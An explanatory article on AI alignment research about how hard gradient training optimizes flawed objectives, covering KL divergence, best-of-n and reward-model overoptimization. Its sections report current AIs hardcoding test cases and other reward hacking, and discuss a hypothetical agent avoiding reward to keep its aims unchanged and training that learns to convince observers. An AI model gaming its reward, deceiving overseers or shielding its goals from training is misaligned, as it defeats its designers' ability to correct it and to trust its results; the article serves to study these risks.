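# How hard gradient training optimizes its objective

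## What it means to say that training optimizes an objective

Neural networks acquire their abilities through gradient training, which adjusts their internal numbers in many small steps to improve a measured score. This score is the objective, and it is either a loss, which training lowers, or a reward, which training raises. Nearly all current AI systems are trained this way, including the language models behind chat assistants and coding agents. An objective seldom captures everything its designers care about, so it matters how hard training optimizes it. Moderate optimization of a flawed objective may produce a useful system with some odd habits, while strong enough optimization may produce a system that scores very well but isn't what anyone wanted.

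The second worry is called edge instantiation. In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry last edited in 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky hypothesized that for most goals people might write down or teach to an advanced AI agent, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an edge of the space of possible outcomes and looks to a human like a "weird extreme". The entry's main example goes back to Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that such an agent would fill the reachable universe with molecule-sized smiley faces. If an agent has 1,000 kilograms of material and earns a point for each smiling face, one-kilogram faces earn it 1,000 points and one-gram faces earn it a million. The objective doesn't constrain the size of the faces, so the best-scoring plan makes them as small as physics allows. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the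 general observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to push every unconstrained aspect to an extreme value.

Capping the score does not obviously help. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. The agent cannot score above 1, but it can still raise its chance of scoring 1 from 99.9% to 99.99% by building helpers that keep refilling the cauldron, which floods the workshop.

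The entry concerns an agent that ranks its own possible plans. It is not about gradient training, and carrying the worry over to training takes an argument with three steps:

1. The best-scoring solution to an imperfect objective is extreme and unwanted.
2. Training finds that solution or comes close to it.
3. So the trained system acts that solution out.

Step 1 is plausible but unproved in general. In an essay on the fragility of value, Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the reasoning behind it as follows. A slightly wrong measure of value may track real value well within a narrow range of options, but an extreme search covers a far larger range, where the correlation breaks down. The option that scores highest on the wrong measure is then no better, in expectation, than one picked at random. Carlsmith adds that this argument is not conclusive, since it still needs an account of when and why the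 correlation breaks down.

Step 3 introduces a further premise, that whatever earned the high score in training is also what the system does in use. A mild version of this premise has some support. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well. For example, they hardcode test cases, writing a program that returns the expected answers to known tests without doing the computation. This misbehaviour is much less extreme than the flooded workshop, and the same piece describes it as still somewhat incoherent.

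The subject here is step 2, which is a claim about a particular numerical procedure, so it can be studied with mathematics and experiments in a way that the other two steps can't. Much of the argument also depends on it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that a version of the worry holds for an agent that fully maximizes a flawed reward, but in their model an agent with suitably limited capabilities produces valuable outcomes instead.

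### How gradient training works

A network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and simple nonlinear functions. The adjustable numbers in that series are its weights, written as θ. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network does with those weights. Language models begin with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The usual measure is log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 0 for a probability of 1.

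The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent takes a small step against the slopes:

new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For example, a network with a single weight w might have the loss (w − 3)², which is lowest at w = 3. If w starts at 0 and η = 0.1, the slope is −6, so the first step moves w to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. Each further step closes a fifth of the remaining distance. After 20 steps, w is about 2.965 and the loss about 0.0012. The weight never reaches 3 exactly, but for this bowl-shaped loss that hardly matters. Real losses have far less regular shapes, and the rule uses only the slope at the current point, so a much better setting on the far side of a ridge has no effect on the step.

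Computing the slopes over all the data at every step would take too much computation, so engineers estimate them from a random sample, called a batch. This procedure is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. The estimates are right on average but noisy. Most training also modifies the plain update rule. Adam, a widely used variant, keeps a running average of each weight's slope and another of the slope's square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. As a result, a weight whose slope is steadily 0.001 and a weight whose slope is steadily 10 both move by about η per step, while a weight whose slope keeps changing sign barely moves.

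The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, in batches that grew to 94.4 million tokens. At the largest batch size, this would take about 350,000 steps, but the actual number is higher because the early batches were smaller. DeepSeek used AdamW, a variant of Adam, to update some of the weights and a newer method, Muon, to update most of them. Muon reshapes the accumulated gradient for a whole matrix of weights so that the step is about equally large along every independent direction of that matrix.

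The objective in this run included more than predicting the next token. DeepSeek added a term for predicting further ahead, with a weight of 0.3 for most of the run, and a very small penalty for uneven use of the network's parts. The loss sometimes spiked, and the engineers set up an automatic response that returned training to a slightly earlier state and temporarily switched to a modified procedure. Saying that such a run "minimizes its loss" is fair shorthand for a long, noisy reduction in loss that engineers oversee and that ends when the budget runs out.

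Reinforcement learning, in which the network acts and receives a reward, usually follows pretraining. Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces the terms with a thermostat. The thermostat reads the room's temperature, turns the heater on or off, and gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. Its policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action at each temperature. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task, and the objective is the policy's average total reward per rollout. In the simplest setting for a language model, a rollout is one prompt and one complete reply. Training samples replies from the current policy, scores them, and shifts the weights so that the tokens in better-scoring replies become more probable. DeepSeek used a method of this type, GRPO, which compares each reply's score with the average for a group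 of replies to the same prompt.

Pretraining and reinforcement learning differ in where their data comes from. In pretraining, the text comes from outside the model, and the loss measures how well the model predicts every token, whatever the model itself would have written. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data, so a reply it never samples cannot receive a reward.

The gap between score and purpose is also plainest in reinforcement learning. Marklund and colleagues write r* for the true reward, which expresses what the designer prefers, and r̂ for the proxy reward, which the agent optimizes in its place. In training from human feedback, the proxy is typically a second network fitted to people's choices between pairs of replies. Lambert calls this signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training against it is prone to over-optimization. The standard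 remedy weakens this optimization by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, which is the policy from before this stage. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

### Three questions inside "how hard does it optimize?"

People who disagree about step 2 are often answering different questions. Some are asking how close the score comes to its maximum. Others are asking how selective the process is, meaning what share of the untrained system's outputs would have scored just as well. Still others are asking how unusual the resulting behaviour is compared with what the designers had in mind.

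These can differ completely. Suppose a company trains a model to answer customers in replies of at most 1,000 characters, and tries three rewards. The numbers are invented.

| Reward | Reply after training | Score, as share of maximum | Untrained replies scoring as high | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point if the reply is under 500 characters | A short, normal reply | 100% | 9 in 10 | Ordinary |
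| 1 point if the reply gives the company's six-digit service code | A normal reply with the right code | 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 | Ordinary, and wanted |
| 1 point per exclamation mark | A reply with 30 exclamation marks | 3% | 1 in 1,000,000 | Strange |

With the length reward, training reaches the maximum score with almost no selection. Producing the service code takes heavy selection, because an untrained model could only guess it, and the result is exactly what the company wanted. Producing the exclamation marks takes equally heavy selection (one in a million is about 20 bits, the information in 20 coin flips), and the customer gets a bizarre reply even though the score is still 97% below its maximum.

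The worry remains even though gradient descent does not reach the global optimum, because behaviour can go wrong long before the score reaches its maximum. A training loss close to zero does not prove danger either. Steps 1 and 2 fit together only where solutions that score near the maximum also behave like the top-scoring solution. This holds in the smile example because, with a fixed amount of material, even half the maximum score requires faces no more than twice the smallest possible size. The service code example has no such link, since perfectly normal replies can get the top score. Which example a real objective resembles depends on the objective and on which of its good solutions training can reach.

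### The dispute over Turner's essay

A well-known exchange on this point took place in 2022, in the comments on "Reward is not the optimization target", an essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Turner argued that it is not true by definition that reinforcement learning produces agents that pursue reward. In Turner's account, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations preceded it, so knowing which policy would earn the most reward is not enough to tell what a trained agent will do.

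Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop training from human feedback, agreed that gradient descent will not find optimal policies and that a safety strategy might try to exploit the shortfall. But he could not see which shortfall Turner had in mind, or why it should change the conclusion. He argued that if one network gets a lower loss than another, that is a strong reason to expect training to produce the first, and possible complications in the shape of the loss do not remove that reason. He also objected that such a general doubt would equally suggest, wrongly, that GPT-3, an early large language model, could never have got from statistical associations between words to their meanings.

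Turner answered with the example of an agent that has so far been rewarded in training for reaching raspberries and is then placed in a maze where a blueberry gives 100 times as much reward. If the agent never goes to the blueberry, no rollout contains that reward, so the update does not push the agent towards it. An agent that understood its own training might even avoid the blueberry on purpose to keep its current aims from changing. Turner added that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without making genetic fitness their main aim, but conceded that supervised learning differs because its gradient points directly towards the desired output. Another commenter doubted the maze example, arguing that an agent able to predict how the blueberry would change it could also predict the larger reward and would presumably go and get it.

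Part of the disagreement is about motive, which step 2 can leave aside, because a policy that floods the workshop from habit earns the same score as one that floods it to earn the score. On the rest, Christiano's demand seems right. Anyone who appeals to training's imperfection has to show that it impedes the path from the starting point to the extreme solutions more than the path to the useful ones. Turner's maze meets that demand, but only when the agent learns from its own behaviour and its exploration stays as narrow as the story assumes.

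### Whether a weaker optimizer is safer

If strong optimization is dangerous, a weak optimizer might be an asset. Yudkowsky lists "limited optimizers" among the few possible remedies for edge instantiation, but he doubts that they are easy to build, because an agent that settles for good enough overall may still contain one stage that ranks candidates and picks the most extreme one.

In a comment on *Greed Is the Root of This Evil* (Ruthenis, 2022), Charlie Steiner argued for weak optimization in training. Designers would like to train on cases in which the AI obeys people in the way they want, but they can only collect cases in which observers think it does. A network that learns the second set perfectly has learned to convince observers, which in Steiner's view amounts to deception. Steiner therefore wrote, "We want SGD to be bad and get stuck on heuristics", hoping that with well-chosen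 training data the heuristics would be sensible and human-scale. Steiner offered this as one approach among several, and said that a better SGD would undermine it unless someone also attends to which solutions the better SGD favours.

Thane Ruthenis had argued in the post itself that this weakness is harmful. Every update has to improve the score immediately. Early in training, the network has no representation of the objective's real target, so the updates build crude rules around whatever correlates with it. Once those rules work tolerably well, little gradient remains to replace them, even after the network has come to represent the target. A capable system could then inherit its aims from the crude rules. On this account, an optimizer that took the shortest path to the best solution, without needing every update to improve the score immediately, would be safer. Neither argument comes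 with an experiment. Steiner's assumes that designers can choose which heuristics training gets stuck on, but Ruthenis's gives a reason to think that this will largely depend on the order in which the network learns its concepts.

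## Measuring optimization pressure in bits and KL divergence

The one-in-a-million share in the service code example is a rough measure of how selective the training was. Yudkowsky proposed a general version in a 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. The score, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the process achieved, so each additional bit halves the share. The second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good. The right service code scores 19.9 bits.

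The measure needs only a ranking of the outcomes and the probability of each without optimization. It doesn't depend on how the process works or how long it takes. In the comments on the post, a reader called Toby objected by comparing two tasks: outputting 10 million identical binary digits, and outputting 10 million binary digits that play as a pleasant song. The first task has only two solutions, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. The song is much harder to produce but scores lower, because many more files would count as a success. Yudkowsky replied that the first task would be harder for someone who guessed at random and learned only whether each guess had succeeded. The bits therefore measure the size of the target, while the effort needed to hit it depends on the method. Gradient training follows slopes, so it can hit targets that random guessing would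 never find.

### KL divergence

Yudkowsky's measure grades a single outcome. A trained policy spreads probability over many outputs, so researchers usually compare the whole distribution before and after training. The KL divergence of a policy π from a reference policy π_ref is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) over outputs y drawn from π

The ratio in the brackets is how many times more likely the output y has become. KL is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit with base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

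The simplest case is a filter, which samples from the reference policy and discards everything outside an acceptable set. If the set has probability p, every output in it becomes 1/p times as likely, so the KL is exactly −ln p. Filtering for the service code gives a KL of ln 1,000,000, which is 13.8 nats or 19.9 bits. This matches Yudkowsky's figure because all the acceptable replies are equally good. With finely graded scores, the two measures differ. An unselected draw from the reference policy has a KL of 0 but averages 1.44 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, because even a random outcome beats some of the alternatives.

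Many current reasoning models train on rewards that are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For such rewards, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that, of all the policies that never give a wrong answer, the closest to the original model in KL divergence is the original model filtered to keep only its right answers. A policy with perfect accuracy therefore has a KL divergence from the original model of at least −ln of the original pass rate, which is 0.69 nats for a model that was right half the time and 4.6 nats for one that was right 1% of the time.

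The KL divergence produced by training may well be larger than this. Dymetman gives a toy model with five possible outputs, of which three are correct and have probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. A policy that produces only these three, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the original model. A policy that always produces the first one has a divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, and gets the same reward, so the extra 1.6 nats reflect only a loss of variety.

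### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-n draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from that policy has a simple formula, which makes it convenient to compare other methods against.

Suppose that no two outputs tie, and label each output with its percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The density of the best draw is the derivative of this, n uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. The KL is the average of the logarithm of that ratio:

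KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because ln u averages −1/n under the density n uⁿ⁻¹. A filter that kept only the top 1/n of outputs would have a KL divergence of ln n. The divergence for best-of-n is up to one nat lower because best-of-n sometimes returns an output outside the top 1/n. For large n, there is a 37% chance that none of the draws lands in the top 1/n.

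| Samples n | KL in nats | KL in bits | A filter with the same KL keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1 output in 1.9 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 1 in 24 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 | 1 in 370 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 1 in 22,000 |
| about 10⁴⁴ | 100 | 144 | 1 in 3 × 10⁴³ |

Best-of-n would need an infeasible 10⁴⁴ samples to move 100 nats from the reference policy, but a trained policy can move that far through many small changes. For example, if the reference policy is equally likely to use either of two words at 145 points in a long reply, and training makes the policy always use one of them, each choice adds 0.69 nats, for a total of about 100. Best-of-n would have to sample a reply with all 145 choices right, whereas training can instill them one at a time.

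*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound for discrete outputs such as text. Its counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, where 1 scores higher. The best of 64 draws is practically always 1, and a policy that always outputs 1 is only 0.69 nats from the reference. The formula gives 3.2 nats and keeps growing with n. The error arises because drawing the same output again increases n without adding selection. If no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and a δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats. The table is therefore reliable for replies of a paragraph or more, where any exact wording is extremely improbable, but it can be badly wrong for one-word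 answers.

Ties between scores have a similar effect. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to continuous outputs and showed that the formula is exact when each output has its own score and the scores vary continuously. A right-or-wrong reward has only two possible scores, so ties are very common. If best-of-n picks at random among the right answers, its KL cannot exceed −ln of the pass rate, however large n is.

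### How many nats reinforcement learning uses

The best-known figure comes from Hilton and Gao (2022) at OpenAI, who used KL divergence to measure how much a process had optimized. In the settings they had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats. The figure dates from the GPT-3 period and applies to training against a learned model of human preferences. Hilton and Gao hoped to go much further with better reward models and training methods.

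They also warned that "not all nats are equal". At small KLs, best-of-n gained more per nat than reinforcement learning. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, uses much more KL than best-of-n. A policy that reinforcement learning has moved by 10 nats may therefore score well below the best of 60,000 samples.

For reasoning models, the most detailed recent measurements are per token. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compared next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning at every position in trained models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. The probabilities barely changed at more than 83% of positions with DAPO, a training recipe that has no KL penalty, and at more than 98% with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe. The few changes still mattered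 a great deal, since letting the trained model choose a small fraction of the tokens in the original model's solutions was enough to recover the gains from training.

These percentages cannot be converted into a total comparable with Hilton and Gao's 10 nats, because the team used Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL that cannot exceed 0.69 nats at any position. Sparse changes can still add up to a large total, because the log-ratio for a whole reply is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sets out. For example, if 2% of the positions in a 10,000-token solution shift by half a nat each, the total shift is 100 nats. That averages 0.01 nats per token, which would total only 2 nats over a 200-token summary. Interpreting a KL figure therefore requires knowing whether it is per token or per reply, and how long the replies are.

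### Where the number misleads

Many of those nats may come from style. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) uses the chain rule to split the KL of a whole output into the KL of the decision it expresses and the average KL of the wording given that decision. Suppose a model makes the same decisions as before but now always opens with a greeting that it used to include in 1% of replies. Its KL from the original model is 4.6 nats, all from the wording. This is almost half of Hilton and Gao's 10 nats, yet no user would be worse off. An evaluator could in principle report only the decision part, but would first have to judge which outputs express the same decision.

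The opposite error is more worrying, because a disastrous change can add very little to the KL. A KL limit constrains a policy's usual behavior much more tightly than its rare behavior. Suppose the reference policy gives some catastrophic reply once in a billion times, and the trained policy gives it once in a thousand. That reply has become a million times likelier, but the total KL is only about 0.013 nats, because the reply contributes to the average only in the one case in a thousand where it occurs. At a million conversations a day, the model would give the catastrophic reply about 1,000 times a day. With a KL limit of 10 nats, the same one-in-a-billion reply could occur about half the time.

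A complete change in a model's answers can also require little KL divergence, if only a few tokens have to change. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers models that earn reward by agreeing with the majority of their own sampled answers. It argues that a KL penalty summed over tokens pushes the change into the final answer, because changing the reasoning would add to the penalty at many more positions. If 40% of a model's answers to a question are the same wrong number, it can learn to give that number every time with a KL divergence of 0.92 nats.

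The direction of the KL divergence also matters. KL as defined above averages over what the new policy does, so it is not very sensitive to what the policy has stopped doing. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked the divergence in both directions during reinforcement learning and reports that a model can collapse onto a few shortcuts without a high KL penalty if the reference policy already took them sometimes. For example, a policy that always takes a shortcut the reference took one time in ten has a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats from the reference, even though it has lost every other way of solving the problem.

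All these figures also depend on the reference. In the ARMOR experiments, the reference was the best model so far, so the count restarted from zero even though that model had already been trained a good deal. If a model already gives the right service code half the time, training it to always do so takes 0.69 nats instead of 13.8. The reference could also be random text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 100-token reply from a fluent model is about 1,050 nats from random text, if the model's own choice of each token has an entropy of 1 nat. By that measure, pretraining accounts for nearly all the optimization and reinforcement learning adds little. Counting bits among weight settings instead of outputs gives another scale. In a 2023 *draft introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair accepts that there is not always an objective choice, and that the more one assumes about a system in advance,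 the less optimization one will find in it.

### Later proposals

Altair refines Yudkowsky's measure by calling it absolute optimization and defining relative optimization as the difference in absolute optimization between two states. A system that moves from the top quarter of outcomes to the top 1,024th goes from 2 bits to 10, a gain of 8. A move down the ranking counts as negative. If the baseline stays fixed, the gains from successive stages of training add up exactly, which is not generally true of KL divergences measured from a series of different references.

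Another fault of Yudkowsky's measure is that it uses only the ranking of outcomes. The second-best of three outcomes gets the same number of bits whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), Matt MacDermott tried replacing the share of probability with a share of expected utility, where utility is a number for how good each outcome is. This failed because adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the measure arbitrarily low. In a follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel listed six formal requirements, including that the measure should rise whenever expected utility rises and that the score for a gamble should be the average of the scores for its outcomes. They proved that any measure that meets all six is expected utility on a different scale.

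The follow-up also presents a measure, suggested by Scott Garrabrant, that avoids the problem by dropping the requirement about gambles. For a given policy, it is the smallest KL from the reference among all policies with at least as high an expected utility. In Dymetman's toy example, the policy that keeps all three right answers and the policy that always gives the first one both get 0.69 nats. The second policy's other 1.6 nats count as "wasted motion", as would the 4.6 nats from a greeting. The measure fixes two faults, since it responds to the size of improvements and ignores changes that don't improve the score.

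Yudkowsky's and Garrabrant's measures both ignore the side effects at the centre of the edge instantiation worry. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin should not land heads the next time someone flips it. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell of machinery around a star) to power its search for any sign that the coin survived. On Yudkowsky's measure, this is just under 1 bit, because an ordinary flip would have satisfied the goal half the time. Garrabrant's measure gives a similarly small number. The plain KL over whole outcomes would be enormous, since Dyson spheres hardly ever appear without optimization. The gap between the KL a policy has used and the least it needed for its score may be the most informative quantity for detecting such side effects. That gap includes extreme side effects, but also greetings and word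 choices, so someone still has to look at the outputs to tell them apart.

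## What a given amount of pressure does to the true goal

Two policies with the same KL divergence from the reference often do differently on the true reward, so KL divergence does not measure risk. Within one training method, though, the relationship between KL divergence and true reward can be very regular. Most later work builds on an experiment that Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Its GPT-3-era models are outdated, but researchers still use its design.

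Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges, because human judgments cost too much to collect at every stage of optimization. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as better, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimization.

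Writing d for the square root of the KL in nats, they found that the gain in gold score followed two curves:

best-of-n: gain = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and proxies. Roughly, α sets how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it later declines. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats) and returns to zero at 25 nats. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, also invented, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at 20 nats and returns to zero at about 148. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher.

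Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve cannot hold near zero, where its slope is infinite. Extrapolated beyond the data, both curves eventually fall without limit.

One prompt in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 replies, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Of 100, it scored a description of a tornado highest, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 and lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. The best of 30,000 defined a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model is evidently a proxy too, so the curves show how one model's scores diverge from another's and don't measure any further gap between the gold score and what people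 want.

### Equal KL, unequal results

Reinforcement learning took more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. Each training step modifies the policy that the previous step produced, and the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of the KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score. They concluded that KL should not be used to compare how much different methods optimize.

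In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, however, the gold score seemed to depend only on the KL reached. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score, so the penalty helped no more than stopping early would have. They warned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

The KL penalty has helped more in later experiments. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on an ordinary proxy did much better with the penalty than without it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights whose replies beat reference replies 52.8% of the time when trained with the penalty and 44.2% without it. Both runs were stopped early based on the training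 win rate, so early stopping alone did not match the penalty there. These are final win rates, though, whereas Gao's null result concerned gold scores at equal KL.

In another experiment, more directly relevant to equal KL, Ackermann's team periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy on a summarization task with a gold reward model. The resets led to higher gold scores than any fixed penalty strength they tried, including at comparable distances from the initial model. The gold score can therefore depend on the path a policy takes during training as well as its distance from the initial model, even within reinforcement learning on a single task.

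Gao and colleagues also made a preliminary comparison of policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights. The larger policy started with a better gold score and gained less. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, although one might expect a larger policy to exploit the proxy's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues added that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs could not.

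### How much true reward a KL budget can buy

In the 2022 experiment, more preference data gave better gold scores, but the results yielded no clean formula for the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain in true reward grows as the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the KL budget in nats and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy.

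In this model, each possible reply has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The reference policy has no information about the rewards, so its average reward is μ. The optimized policy can use the comparisons but must keep its KL from the reference within K. Its gain is at most σ√(2K), which the proof shows in three steps.

1. For any two distributions P and Q and any function f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P ‖ Q) + ln(average of e^f under Q). The difference between the two sides is itself a KL divergence, from P to a version of Q reweighted by e^f, and a KL divergence is never negative.
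2. Let P describe the rewards together with the optimized policy's choice, and let Q do the same for the reference policy. Set f = t(R − μ), where R is the chosen reply's reward and t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the average of e^f under Q is at most e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes t × gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2.
3. This holds for every t, so the best choice is the one that makes the right side smallest, t = √(2K)/σ. Each term then equals σ√(K/2), and the sum is σ√(2K).

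For K = 10 nats, the limit is √20, or about 4.5 standard deviations. Best-of-n with perfect knowledge of the rewards comes close, since the best of 60,000 normal draws averages about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean. Quadrupling K to 40 nats only doubles the limit.

The number of comparisons sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and only some fraction p of those will suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other reply, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM candidates. This limits the gain to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the limit is 4.2 standard deviations, and increasing the KL budget beyond 8.7 nats does not raise this limit. Making use of each further nat requires about 2.7 times as much data.

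Both limits only cap improvement, so a policy that made ideal use of the comparisons would neither gain nor lose from surplus budget. The decline that Gao and colleagues saw must therefore come from errors that real reward models make and an ideal one would not.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave best-of-n its highest gold score. With the smallest proxy, a formula based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. Growth in proportion to √M explained only 80.3%, and growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%.

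The evidence that the gain grows very slowly with data is therefore strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The square root fit the larger proxies better. The two formulas are hard to tell apart because the natural logarithm of M only doubles over the range tested, from 6.4 to 12.6. All the experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, so the formula has not been tested on a policy changed by training.

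### When a KL limit does not limit the reward

The second step of the proof requires the average of e^(t(R − μ)) to be finite. That average is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward, one whose chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential in x, so the proof no longer limits the average reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target and any positive KL budget, some policy within the budget has an average reward above the target.

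The proof takes the rare replies with a reward above some large threshold t and raises their total probability slightly, to c/t for a constant c. These replies then add at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rose. In a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t rises, while the gain in average reward remains.

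For example, suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³, so that one reply in 10¹⁸ scores above a million. Raising the chance of such a reply to 1 in 100,000, a 10¹³-fold increase, adds about 15 to the average reward, with a KL of 0.0003 nats. If the chance of a reward above x were e^(−x) instead, a light tail, the same change would add about 10 to the average, with a KL of 10 nats.

The proxy reward can be treated as the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, a policy can reach an enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, while its true reward is no better than the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means only that optimization loses all its benefit.

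The theorem proves that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that whether training finds them depends on the training dynamics. In the example, reinforcement learning would first have to sample a reply that occurs once in 10¹⁸ attempts, unless smaller rewards led towards it step by step. Current reward models also seem to be light-tailed. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 ordinary chatbot replies with an open reward model, the scores were roughly normal.

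A different measure of distance would close the loophole. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios much more heavily than KL does. In the example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 18.4 nats, compared with 0.0003 for KL. They prove that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the average reward bounded for a class of heavy tails that thin out faster than 1/x³. They also prove that best-of-n stays under control for the same class, because n samples seldom include a reward far out in the tail.

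### When the errors are light-tailed

Kwa and colleagues also proved a more reassuring result. If the true reward and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens towards zero. This happens because the proxy reward is the sum of the true reward and the error, so selecting for a high proxy reward selects for both. If both are normal with the same variance, half of every gain in the proxy reward is a gain in true reward, and the true reward never starts to fall.

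Independence is a strong assumption, and it's not enough for the errors to average zero at every level of true quality. Suppose true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad replies but noisy for middling ones, with an error whose standard deviation is 2. The highest proxy scores then go almost entirely to middling replies with large positive errors. No matter how high a proxy score is required, the average true quality of the replies that reach it never gets much above 1.

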